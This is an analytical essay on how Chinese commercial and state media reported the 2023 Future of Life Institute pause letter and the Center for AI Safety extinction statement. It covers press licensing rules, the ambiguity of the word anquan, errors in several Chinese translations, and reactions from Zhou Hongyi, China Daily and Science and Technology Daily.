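# How Chinese media covered the 2023 AI pause letter and the AI extinction statement

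## The two statements and the Chinese press that reported them

In the spring of 2023 two non-profit organisations published short texts in English about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March, the pause letter, urged AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May, a single sentence, ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Famous scientists and executives signed both. The texts reached readers in China through a press licensed by the state and largely owned by the Communist Party and the government. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2024) wrote that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers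 shared the concern about extreme risks. Press coverage of the two texts is one dated record of how that concern spread, and it can be compared with what China's leaders said and when.

### What the two texts asked for

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), runs to roughly 600 words. Its central demand is that all AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause should be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also proposes longer-term policies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content and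 liability for harm. It expressly does not call for a pause on AI development in general.

The pause letter presents its reasons as questions about machines flooding information channels with propaganda, the automation of jobs, and nonhuman minds that might replace people, ending with "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter, so an editor could report it quite accurately as a story about jobs and misinformation.

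The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), an online forum post stamped 04:04 on 29 March, linked to it. If the timestamp is in UTC, the post went up on the evening of 28 March in California and just after noon on 29 March in Beijing. Fortune (2023) reported the letter on 29 March, when it had more than 1,100 signatories. A Chinese report from 29 March was therefore as prompt as the American ones. A Chinese article that gives 22 March as the release date has copied the date on the letter.

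The best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Institute staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio and Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute also admits there that somebody shared the embargoed letter on social media too soon, and that pranksters or malicious users added false names before it was ready to publish. Names in first-day articles, in any language, therefore need checking against a later list. The signature count in an article also helps to date it roughly. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the count above 1,800 on 31 March, and the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 by 5 May.

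The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May 2023. The short text begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The center said it aimed to open up discussion of the most severe risks and to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts take them seriously. The signatories at the top of the list were Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, along with the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so false names are less of a concern here. Both lists of signatories include academics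 at Chinese institutions.

The pause letter and the extinction statement gave newsrooms different kinds of story. The pause letter had an addressee, a deadline and a technical threshold, so a reporter could ask a company whether it would comply. Follow-up stories came within days. Reuters reported on 31 March that four AI experts were unhappy that the letter had cited their work. The letter also raised the question of whether a pause would let other countries catch up, and the institute answered in its FAQs that six months was too short for that. Editors in Beijing or Shanghai would have taken "other countries" to include China, so they could turn the letter into a story about Chinese companies almost immediately.

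The extinction statement contained no specific demand that anyone could meet or refuse. It was news because of who had signed it, especially the heads of companies building the technology. They had been missing from the pause letter in March. That letter's list of prominent signatories, as of 5 May, includes three DeepMind research scientists but no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. In the press release for the statement, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, did call for guardrails, institutions and global action, but a journalist who quoted only the one-sentence statement had no policy to report. The sentence was, however, hard to soften. A newspaper could cover the pause letter without mentioning the end of humanity, but it couldn't cover the extinction statement that way.

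The institute's page offers the pause letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Chinese, so readers of Chinese depended on translations or summaries by others.

### Who owns the outlets, and who reads them

A Chinese outlet's owner and intended audience matter most for interpreting its coverage. The owner does not always indicate the audience, because the state publishes for foreigners as well as for its own citizens.

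| Group | Examples | Owner | Main readers | Position under the news rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central state media | Xinhua, People's Daily | Party or central government | Mainland public, in Chinese | Report news; other sites may repost them |
| Local Party papers | Wenhui Bao (Shanghai), Beijing Daily | Local Party or government bodies | One city or province, plus readers online | Report news; other sites may repost those on an approved list |
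| Outward-facing editions | China Daily, the English Global Times | Party or government | Foreigners, in English | Report news, mostly for use abroad |
| Commercial media | Sina, Sohu, NetEase | Private investors | Mainland public, in Chinese | May repost approved sources; may not gather current-affairs news |
| WeChat accounts | Feeds of newspapers, companies and individual writers | Whoever runs the account | Users of WeChat, China's main messaging app | Depends on the owner |

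WeChat accounts overlap with the other groups. A public account is a feed of articles inside the app. Both People's Daily and a private technology writer can run one, so an item's appearance on WeChat doesn't show whether it was official.

The outward-facing editions need the most caution because they are the easiest for foreign researchers to find and read. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) is an ordinary domestic court story on the newspaper's English-language US site. The menu above it links to a Global Edition, an Asian site, a French section and a separate Chinese-language site. An article on one of these need not appear on another. Most people in China read their news in Chinese, so an English article about the pause letter is weak evidence of what they saw. It does show that a state newspaper was willing to present the subject to foreigners,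 and perhaps how it wanted China to look to them. The evidence of what domestic readers saw is much stronger if a matching text appears on the Chinese-language site or in Xinhua's Chinese service with a similar date. Some domestic readers do use the English pages, which include a bilingual section, but they are hardly the general public.

### Who may report news and who may repost it

Chinese law treats gathering news and reposting it as separate activities. DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017) is an English translation of the main rules, which took effect on 1 June 2017. Anyone who offers "news information" to the public online, including through public accounts, needs a licence. Only news organisations, companies they control, and bodies under a news or propaganda department may obtain a licence to gather and publish news. Private capital may not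 enter newsgathering. Other licence holders may only repost news or run a platform. Sites that repost must take their copy from central or provincial news organisations, or from others that the state specifies. They must preserve the meaning of the headline and text and name the original source and author.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, keeps a list of sources whose news other sites may legally carry. China Media Project (2021), a research group that studies the Chinese press, described the October 2021 version, which applied when both texts came out. That version includes no foreign media or ordinary WeChat accounts. China Media Project (2025) later counted 1,358 entries on it, of which 286 were central, 992 provincial and 80 government platforms. The regulator dropped Caixin, one of the country's most respected news organisations, which had been on the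 first list. Caixin could still report, but other sites could no longer legally carry its news.

The rules therefore extend the reach of central media. One Xinhua dispatch can appear on dozens of sites within hours, but those copies reflect a single editorial decision. Local Party papers have some of the same reach, but they answer to local propaganda officials, so a city paper's choice of story may reveal little about Beijing's position. The rules formally required a commercial portal to wait for an approved outlet to write about the pause letter before covering it as current affairs.

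In practice, portals had built their own reporting teams by 2016, and Fortune (2016) noted that websites had widely ignored the restrictions until the regulator began to fine them. That summer the authorities also ordered several news channels at Sina, Sohu, NetEase and Ifeng to close, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing cyberspace watchdog ‘orders news arms of major portals to close’*. The Inquirer's *China shuts down online news operations* explained that staff at private portals were accredited only for sport and entertainment and had to use state copy for politics and society.

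The 2017 regulations do not explicitly mention technology. They define news information as reporting and comment on politics, the economy, military matters, foreign affairs and "other such social public affairs". A specialist site or WeChat account might therefore be able to publish a translated letter from AI researchers as technology news, without an official source. The rules would be much more likely to cover commentary on whether the Chinese government should halt AI training. This is an interpretation of the text, and an official could read it more strictly.

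Private accounts were under some pressure when the pause letter appeared in the last days of March 2023. A regulator's summary of enforcement in the first quarter, which DoNews' *网信中国* lists under 30 April, mentions a special campaign against disorder among "self-media" (自媒体), accounts run by individuals or small private teams. The summary does not connect the campaign with AI.

In addition to licensing, censorship rules require platforms to delete prohibited content when they find it, keep a record and tell the authorities. In 2016 Business Standard reported that a NetEase feature about a corruption inquiry into a provincial official had disappeared from the internet. So an article that can't be found today may still have been published in 2023, especially on a commercial site or private account, where articles also disappear for ordinary reasons such as a closed account.

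Reposts fill some of these gaps. A properly labelled repost preserves the name of the original outlet, often with its date, but labels on private accounts are unreliable. Xinhua's *网信部门严管“自媒体”未规范标注信息来源行为* (2026), a Chinese-language notice of 27 July 2026, reported that platforms had acted against 3,704 accounts over missing or vague sources for current-affairs posts and had corrected the labels on short videos more than 48,000 times. The vague labels it singled out included "news from foreign media" (外媒消息). A repost that credits a named newspaper is decent evidence that the newspaper ran the item, while one that credits "foreign media" shows only when the repost itself appeared.

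### Safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and readers can only tell which from context. For years Chinese leaders have used the phrase 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, which can be correctly translated as "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable" or "ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable". "Safe" makes English readers think of systems that stay under human control, while "secure" makes them think of hackers or dependence on foreign suppliers. Sheehan judged from context that the leaders who used the phrase had mainly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology.

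In writing about AI, the word 安全 (safety or security) covers at least the extreme risks discussed in the two 2023 texts, the cybersecurity of AI models, and "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's output. A headline about 人工智能安全 may concern any of these. Even the name of the Center for AI Safety, translated literally as 人工智能安全中心, could be read as the name of a cybersecurity institute.

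A count of Chinese articles that use *anquan* would therefore overstate interest in the risks that the signatories had in mind. Narrower words are a better guide. 灭绝 (extinction) is almost unambiguous, and 失控 (loss of control) is fairly clear when it refers to an AI system rather than a market or a rumour. When an article uses only *anquan*, readers have to infer the meaning from the surrounding sentences, which is not always possible.

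## How commercial media brought the pause letter to Chinese readers

The pause letter became public at midday in China. Time magazine's report, Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), is timestamped 04:01 UTC on 29 March, or 12:01 in Beijing, and Stein-Perlman's forum post is timestamped three minutes later. The close timing suggests that the embargo ended at noon Beijing time. A Chinese version from 28 March could only have come from the leaked copy, and none with that date has turned up.

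### The first Chinese reports

The earliest dated Chinese item is an opinion article, Founder Park's *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？* (2023). Founder Park, a WeChat account of the technology outlet Geek Park (极客公园), published it on 29 March, within twelve hours of the letter's release. The full headline means "A thousand people jointly call for a halt to AI research? A good question, but more like performance art". A summary line calls the affair the first big "farce" (闹剧) of the "pre-AGI era" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). This wording comes from copies that appeared on Sina and NetEase within ten minutes of each other on 29 September 2026. The summary sounds like hindsight and may be newer than the article. The article is labelled a twelve-minute read, so shorter news items probably came before it that afternoon.

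At 23:23 the same evening, a user of FishC (鱼C), a forum for people learning to program, posted the letter under its English title, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, with a Chinese translation by the forum's subtitling group below each English paragraph (FishC, 2023). A screenshot from nine minutes earlier showed 1,125 signatures. The user introduced the Future of Life Institute as a 著名安全机构, a "well-known safety organisation", which could equally mean a well-known security agency.

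Chuangtoutiao (创头条), a news site for start-ups, had a second full translation online by 10:21 the next morning (*公开信全文*, 2023). It credited the text to 半导体风向标 ("Semiconductor Weathervane"), evidently a specialist account, which must have posted it earlier.

Two more WeChat articles survive as undated copies on redian.news, a site that mirrors WeChat posts: *别让GPT-4再进化!马斯克带头签署千人联名信,紧急呼吁AI实验室立即暂停研究* and *马斯克签署千人联名信*. The first appears beside a link to a story about the fake picture of a fashionably dressed pope that spread worldwide in late March 2023, so it probably dates from around then. Both copies have lost most of their text but kept the letter's footnotes, which a short news item would not usually include, so the originals were probably full translations. Neither copy names the account that wrote it.

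This speed was normal. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), an article by an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, observed that several Chinese outlets swiftly translate and analyse interviews with figures such as Altman, Bengio and Russell. Bengio and Russell were at the top of the pause letter's list of signatories, and the letter was short enough to translate in an evening.

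The state newspaper China Youth Daily also reported the letter early, but the article's exact date is uncertain. Its reporter 张渺 (Zhang Miao), in *马斯克等全球千名科技人士联名 呼吁暂停更强大的AI开发* (2026), presented the letter as "the latest news" after mentioning a story that the paper had run on 27 March. The text survives in a Sina repost of June 2026 without its original date. It is therefore unclear whether portals had approved copy to repost when Founder Park and FishC published. Both ran their own text instead of an official dispatch. That fits the idea that technology sites could treat the letter as technology news, outside the rules on current affairs, but it doesn't prove that any official saw it that way.

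### Musk in the headlines

The letter lists Bengio first, Russell second and Musk third, and FishC kept that order, but the headlines put Musk first. Musk "signs" the letter in one WeChat headline and "takes the lead in signing" it (带头签署) in the other. Chuangtoutiao's headline is "Musk calls for a pause on giant AI experiments", and it gives its source's title as "Musk's open letter (full text)". By 21 April, a programmer's blog post, CSDN's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), had "Elon Musk, March 22 2023" after the title, where a reader would expect the author's name.

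American and British newsrooms did much the same. Time's headline was about Musk, and Reuters called the campaign "Musk-backed". Musk had signed the letter, but institute staff wrote it. Readers who thought Musk wrote it had an easy reason to distrust it, since he had co-founded OpenAI, later broken with it, and now seemed to be asking it to stop.

The headlines also overstated the letter's demand, which was to pause only the training of the most powerful systems. Founder Park and both WeChat articles wrote of halting "AI research" or simply "research" (研究). One redian.news copy was headlined "GPT-4 is too dangerous, all AI labs must immediately halt research!", although the letter did not ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4. China Youth Daily was closer, with "pause the development of more powerful AI". Someone who read only the commercial headlines would have thought the proposal was far broader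 than it was, and would have found it easier to dismiss as posturing.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a joint winner of the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, gave sceptics of the letter a prominent name to cite. LeCun's name had appeared among the signatures by mistake or mischief, and a commenter on the forum thread *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* wrote with dismay that LeCun had apparently not signed. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that people who really had signed were backing away from their positions. The topic tags on NetEase's copy of the Founder Park article, 网易's *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？* (2026), include Microsoft, Musk and LeCun. LeCun was therefore very likely part of the article's argument on the day of release, but a tag can't show how large a part, or whether the article used the refusal to sign to rebut the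 letter or only to report a split. Either use would have been easy, since two of the award's three joint winners were now on opposite sides.

Researchers whose work the letter cited criticised it within days. On 3 April, the Hong Kong brokerage uSMART Securities carried a Chinese version of the Reuters story, *馬斯克等千人聯名呼籲暫停研發更強大的AI,人工智能專家:一些說法“精神錯亂*. In the headline, "AI experts" call some of the letter's claims "deranged", but the text is more sober. It reports the critics' complaint that the institute put imagined doomsday scenarios ahead of pressing problems such as racist or sexist bias in machines, and mentions Margaret Mitchell, a former head of AI ethics research at Google whose paper the letter had cited.

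This version made the letter look even more like Musk's by wrongly describing the institute as funded mainly by the Musk Foundation. Reuters had made the same mistake, then corrected it to say that the foundation was a major donor, not the primary one. The Chinese text is in traditional characters on a Hong Kong site, so it isn't direct evidence of what mainlanders read. But it opens with "news from the morning of 3 April, Beijing time", a formula common on mainland portals, and the brokerage may have taken the text from one.

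The letter was still being described as Musk's project three years later. In July 2026 the business site Huxiu ran an article from a WeChat account about a later appeal, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Its summary describes the 2023 initiative as led by Musk, started by people outside the industry and joined by no core figures at the leading companies. The last point is nearly right, because no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic signed. The word "outside" is less accurate, because the signatories included three DeepMind scientists and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI.

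It is unclear how Huxiu itself and Caixin handled the dispute in the spring of 2023. No reports on the letter from that spring have turned up from The Paper, a Shanghai news site, or 36Kr, which covers start-ups. All four are large outlets with their own reporters, and they may have been more careful than the technology accounts about what the letter asked and who wrote it. The known coverage comes mostly from specialist feeds and amateurs, so it is weak evidence about the average reader of business news.

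### Five Chinese versions against the English

Chuangtoutiao, FishC and CSDN each have enough Chinese text to compare with the English, and the redian.news copy of the "too dangerous" article adds fragments. A version from Taiwan, *暫停巨型 AI 實驗* on Cofacts, can also be compared and was not subject to mainland censorship. Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking community, received the text as a message circulating online. A volunteer replied that the letter was genuine but that experts disagreed with it.

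The table shows how each version treats three politically or philosophically delicate passages.

| Version | "loss of control of our civilization" | "unelected tech leaders" | "(especially to democracy)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FishC, 29 March | "civilization going out of control" | Kept | Kept |
| Chuangtoutiao, 30 March | Kept, in broken grammar | Kept | Missing |
| CSDN, 21 April | Kept | Kept | Breaks off after "especially" |
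| redian.news, undated | "an out-of-control civilization" | Not in the surviving fragments | Kept, as "the democratic system" |
| Cofacts, Taiwan, undated | Kept, most literally | Kept | Kept, as "damage to democracy" |

All five versions include the question about civilization, but its meaning varies. In the English, "we" lose control of our own civilization, and Cofacts reproduces this exactly. FishC's 文明失控 leaves out the people who lose control, so a Chinese reader could picture riots or economic collapse just as easily as machines taking over. Searches for 失控 (loss of control) also need some care. The word appears only once in the Chuangtoutiao version, where it describes the "out-of-control race" between AI labs, so a search would find that article even though the word doesn't refer to civilization there.

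Three of the versions also mistranslate the question just before it, about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In the English, "obsolete" is a verb and "us" is its object. In the CSDN and Cofacts versions, the minds themselves "go out of date" (过时) and then replace us, and in the Chuangtoutiao version they are weeded out (被淘汰). The FishC version correctly has the machines making us obsolete.

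**Unelected leaders.** All four versions that preserve this part of the letter keep the word "unelected" (未经选举), even though China's leaders do not face competitive elections. FishC and Chuangtoutiao make the line stronger, saying that such decisions must "absolutely" not go to unelected tech leaders. CSDN translates "leaders" as 领导人, the usual Chinese word for heads of state and senior Party figures. The only loss is in "tech", which all four translate as 技术. That word suggests engineering more than the technology business, so the criticism seems aimed a little more at chief engineers than at billionaires.

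**Democracy.** The letter asks for well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption AI will cause, "especially to democracy". FishC kept the phrase but wrote that AI "may", rather than "will", cause the turmoil. The redian.news fragment translates "disruption" as 变革, which means transformation or reform and often has positive connotations, and "well-resourced" as 资深 ("veteran").

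The only whole phrase missing from Chuangtoutiao's Chinese translation is the mention of democracy. Somebody may have cut it out of caution, but the translation keeps the line about unelected leaders and the words "political disruption", and the full English text, including the mention of democracy, appears just below it on the same page. The word 民主 (democracy) is also not forbidden in China; the Party lists it among its own "core socialist values". A cautious editor or an automatic filter could have removed the phrase, or it could have been left out by mistake.

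The break in the CSDN version is even weaker evidence of censorship. The Chinese text stops after 尤其是 ("especially") with a full stop, leaving the bracket open. A censor would presumably have removed the whole bracketed phrase. The Chinese text of several harmless paragraphs is also missing, including the closing one about an "AI summer", so the most likely explanation is a fault in how the page was saved.

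The oddest error is in the first sentence of the Chuangtoutiao version, which mistranslates "human-competitive intelligence", the letter's term for AI that can match people at general tasks. Chinese has two common words for intelligence. 智能 means mental ability, as in 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), while 情报 means the information that spies and analysts collect. Chuangtoutiao uses 情报 after the word for "competitive", which produces 竞争情报, the established term for research on business rivals. The sentence therefore warns about AI systems that possess human market research, and the letter's premise that machines are catching up with people is lost. FishC wrote of AI "close to human intelligence", which is loose but conveys the idea.

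The worst error is in a sentence with no political content, the one explaining what the letter demands. The letter says the labs would only be leaving a "dangerous race" to build ever-bigger black-box models whose behaviour nobody can predict. In Chuangtoutiao, the labs should step back from the dangerous race *in order to advance towards* (以便向……前进) larger black-box models. Cofacts has a similar error, in which the labs retreat *to* such models from the race. A reader who took either version literally would think the signatories wanted bigger models.

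FishC avoided that mistake but made others. Its translators called on "all labs that are training" systems more powerful than GPT-4 to stop. The English addresses all AI labs, so it also asks those not yet training such a system not to start. Under FishC's wording, a Chinese company still working on a weaker system had no reason to think the letter applied to it. The letter also calls for safety protocols that make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal court. In FishC's version, the protocols ensure that the safety of AI "does not exceed the range of reasonable doubt", which is close to meaningless. Chuangtoutiao's translation has other faults but uses the correct legal phrase.

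Chuangtoutiao and CSDN both translate "governments" in the letter's phrase "governments should step in" as 各国政府, "the governments of all countries", which includes Beijing more plainly than the English does. FishC uses just "government" but translates "moratorium" as 禁止令, "prohibition order". A translator trying to avoid connecting the letter to Chinese policy is unlikely to have made these choices.

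The versions in FishC, Chuangtoutiao and Cofacts translate "aligned" as 一致 ("consistent"). In AI research, "aligned" describes systems whose goals match what people intend, and Chinese researchers now usually write 对齐 for it. A reader new to the subject would not have guessed that 一致 referred to a research problem.

Much of this reads like machine translation. CSDN and Chuangtoutiao both translate "training" as 培训, the word for training staff. CSDN's footnotes translate the name of Time magazine as 时间到了, "time's up", and Cofacts translates AI "models" as 楷模, "role models". The Taiwanese text also repeatedly writes "system" as 係統, an error that automatic conversion from simplified characters often produces, so it may not be as independent of mainland wording as its origin suggests. FishC's version reads most naturally and shows the fewest signs of machine translation.

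If software did most of the translating, missing or distorted phrases are poor evidence of anyone's political judgement. The errors appear in harmless sentences about as often as in politically sensitive ones. These versions largely preserved the letter's political content but sometimes garbled its reasoning.

### Whether anyone censored the letter

No leaked press instruction about the pause letter or documented deletion of an article about it has turned up. If anything, the surviving pages suggest that the authorities tolerated the letter. The FishC thread was still online in November 2026, including its references to unelected leaders and democracy. In 2026, Sina and NetEase again carried the Founder Park article, and Sina again carried the China Youth Daily report. These two portals, among the country's biggest, probably would not have done so if the letter had been blacklisted.

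This evidence is biased because it includes only what survived. A deleted WeChat article normally leaves a notice at its old address showing whether the author removed it or it was removed for breaking the rules. The copies on redian.news don't lead back to the original addresses, so the fate of the originals is unknown. The paragraphs missing from these copies are not a sign of censorship, because the site removed ordinary text and kept a fragment that mentions democracy, the opposite of what a censor would do.

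Self-censorship would leave even less trace, because an editor who decided not to write about a moratorium in China left nothing to delete. Private accounts had reason to be careful, since the letter appeared during the regulator's campaign against "self-media". The Chinese headlines quoted here are about Musk, GPT-4 and unnamed "AI labs", and none mentions China or its government. That may reflect caution, or only that the letter came from America and named an American product.

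Public reaction on these pages was also limited. The Chuangtoutiao page shows what are apparently 13,239 views, with eight likes and no comments. The FishC thread received four replies in its first day. One mocked the idea of AI labs auditing themselves, although the letter had asked for audits by independent outside experts and the translation directly above was correct on that point.

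## What state media said about the pause letter, and what surveys found

State media reported the pause letter on the day it became public, at least in English. CGTN, the foreign-language arm of the state broadcaster, published *Experts call to pause training AI models more powerful than GPT-4* (2023) on 29 March. The short article drew on Reuters and took no side. It reported that more than 1,000 people had signed the letter and that they wanted developers to work with policymakers on regulation. It left out their fallback demand for a government moratorium and included no Chinese reaction.

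### The objections of 30 March

The first Chinese reaction in these outlets came the next afternoon from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security. He had responded to the letter on Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023) reported his post on China Daily's website at 17:32 on 30 March. Global Times published a longer account, *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), 48 minutes later.

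Zhou argued that GPT would bring an industrial revolution more important than the invention of the internet. By raising productivity, it would make countries more competitive, so China had to catch up. He estimated that Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4 and concluded that it was "too early to worry about the risks". He also thought that AI's evolution no longer depended on what any individual wanted, which would make an appeal to stop it pointless.

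The two-year gap is more relevant to the pause than to the risks. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a company two years behind that level had nothing to suspend. Zhou could fairly say that the proposal would not delay China's own models. But the dangers the letter described did not depend on where a system was built. If a model in California escaped its developers' control, that would be a problem for China too, however far behind Chinese companies were.

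Zhou's most memorable line, in the Global Times' translation, was that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". The Chinese word behind "security" was presumably *anquan*, which also means "safety", so in Chinese the line sounds like a direct reply to the signatories. But they were worried about the safety of AI systems, while Zhou was talking about the security of a country that lacks them.

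Zhou was also less relaxed about the technology than the state reports suggested. Jiang, in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, an article for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), quoted parts of the post that China Daily and the Global Times did not use. Zhou predicted that models somewhere between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would become conscious and even evolve into a new species, and said nobody had a definitive answer to the security challenges this would bring. The Global Times kept only a vague reference to something "beyond human imagination" on GPT's evolutionary path. Zhou accepted much of what frightened the signatories but disagreed with them about what China should do. A short business report would naturally lead with the disagreement, but foreign readers who saw only the two state outlets' reports would have missed Zhou's ambivalence.

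The Global Times also cited a second critic, Jin Xianmin, who researches quantum communication at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Jin objected on principle, saying that civilization should be able to move forward and that nobody should call for a halt to technological progress. The newspaper did quote the letter's questions about propaganda and about nonhuman minds that might replace people, but it left out the next question, about losing control of civilization.

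The only government remarks in the article were from 24 February, a month before the letter, though a reader could mistake them for a response to it. Officials at the Ministry of Science and Technology promised continued strong support for AI. The minister, Wang Zhigang, called ChatGPT a hot topic and asked how to handle it ethically and promote development while allowing for the "duality" of scientific achievements, meaning their capacity for good and harm.

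China Daily published a broader story based on remarks by speakers at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. They spoke on 30 March, the day of Zhou's post. China Daily began by reporting that "leading Chinese tech companies" did not want a pause or slowdown and would put more effort into responsible AI instead.

Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech recognition company iFlytek, did not want GPT-4 technology to stop or slow down, and said that "once tech advances, there is no way to stop or reverse it". She also called the technology a double-edged sword and asked for AI that is "safe, controllable and benefits human beings", wording close to what China's leaders had used for years. Her remark about reversing technology goes beyond the letter, which only asked labs to delay training their next models.

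Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of the search company Baidu, advised Chinese companies to act as soon as possible "instead of thinking too much". Shen expected generative AI to create new occupations, with more than half of people becoming "instructors" who guide AI through its tasks. The economist Justin Yifu Lin of Peking University told people to embrace technological change rather than worry about it. Lin conceded that there might be fewer jobs but said people would have more opportunities to enjoy life.

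These quotations only partly support the opening sentence. Shen was giving business advice and Lin was talking about employment, and neither mentioned a pause in the remarks China Daily quoted. The "leading Chinese tech companies" that opposed a pause were iFlytek, represented by Du, and 360, represented by Zhou. None of the four addressed the letter's central claim that the builders of these systems cannot understand or reliably control them.

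On 2 April CGTN covered the letter's Western critics in *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023). The article reproduced much of the Reuters story, including its mistaken claim that the Musk Foundation was the institute's main funder. It also reported a criticism that had little to do with Musk, from Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter cited. She argued that present-day AI could already affect decisions on climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. The article included a reply from the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who said Musk had no role in drafting the letter, though Chinese commercial headlines had attributed it to him.

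### The column that called for a pause

On Monday 3 April China Daily printed the opposite opinion in *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), a column of fewer than 300 words without a personal byline. After summarising the letter, the writer cited the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a set of 23 guidelines for AI research that more than 2,000 professionals and scholars had signed, and noted that more than 100 other sets of principles and documents had appeared since. The writer argued that ethics had to become part of research itself as technology reached deeper into people's lives, and that cutting-edge technology increasingly posed risks to human survival, some of them irreversible. The writer therefore called for pressing "a suspension button" for giant AI systems, describing this as the "only way" to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable.

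That is stronger than the letter, whose signatories wanted the pause mainly to give experts time to write safety rules. The column's reasoning is also thin. The writer presumably thought that six years of principles had failed to restrain anyone, but the column never makes that point, and without it the principles are no reason for a pause. The column does not discuss who would order the pause, how anyone would verify it, or whether Chinese laboratories should stop too. It also does not respond to Zhou's argument about national competitiveness, which China Daily had published four days earlier.

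In China Daily's online version of the column, the photograph at the top has a caption taken from the Boao report. Readers therefore saw that leading Chinese companies opposed a pause just before they read that one was urgently needed. An editor probably reused the picture with its old caption.

The column may have come from the Beijing News (新京报), a Chinese-language daily under the city's Party authorities, rather than from China Daily itself. The print version ends with the words "BEIJING NEWS", which the online version lacks. This closing line evidently identifies the source, since *ChatGPT bubble seems to be bursting* (Zhang, 2023), a comment piece that China Daily ran nine days later, has the writer's name and "CHINA DAILY" in the same place.

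The column's wording is consistent with a translation from Chinese. It says the letter stresses the importance of "reaching a security agreement". That phrase does not appear in the Future of Life Institute's letter, which instead calls for "shared safety protocols". The Chinese 安全协议 can mean either "safety protocol" or "security agreement", so someone translating a Chinese article back into English could easily have made the change. Similarly, the letter's call for "safe" AI became a call for "secure" AI. The Chinese original has not turned up, so it is unclear whether it was longer or more specific about China.

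China Daily belongs to the state, and its editors would hardly print a demand that they knew the leadership had rejected. The column is therefore decent evidence that they had received no firm instruction against a pause by 3 April. Zhou's remarks, published in the same newspaper within a week of the column, are equally good evidence that they had received no instruction in favour of one, so the editors were probably not following an official line on the subject.

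The column is not reliable evidence of the central government's position. An outward-facing edition has its own reasons for printing such a piece, since it shows foreigners that the Chinese press shares their worries. The credit to the Beijing News makes that explanation less convincing, because the text was apparently written first for readers in Beijing. Even so, an opinion column in a city newspaper does not commit the central government to anything, and the original author may simply have read the letter and agreed with it.

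### What appeared in Chinese

No item on the pause letter from the spring of 2023 has turned up in the Chinese-language output of Xinhua, People's Daily, Guangming Daily, the domestic state broadcaster CCTV, or Huanqiu Shibao (环球时报), the Chinese-language sister of the English Global Times. But search engines cover old Chinese newspaper pages badly, and it would be odd if Xinhua, with its large foreign news service, had passed over a story with Musk's name in it. The surviving evidence is too thin to show whether any of the five reported on the proposed pause, endorsed it or rejected it.

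Among central newspapers, China Youth Daily reported the letter in Chinese, apparently within days. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), the newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology, published an opinion column, *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023), on an English-language page on 13 April. Gong largely sided with the signatories. Gong acknowledged the complaint that the letter dwelt on hypothetical, long-term risks, and a prediction by the American technology site The Verge that it would have no effect on AI research. Gong countered with harms that had already begun, such as biased answers, misinformation and students cheating, and with a warning from the European police agency Europol about phishing and cybercrime.

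Gong then cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" independent review might be important before the training of future systems. "That 'some point' is NOW," Gong wrote, making the letter's argument in almost the same words. Gong judged that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit in which it is written is correct".

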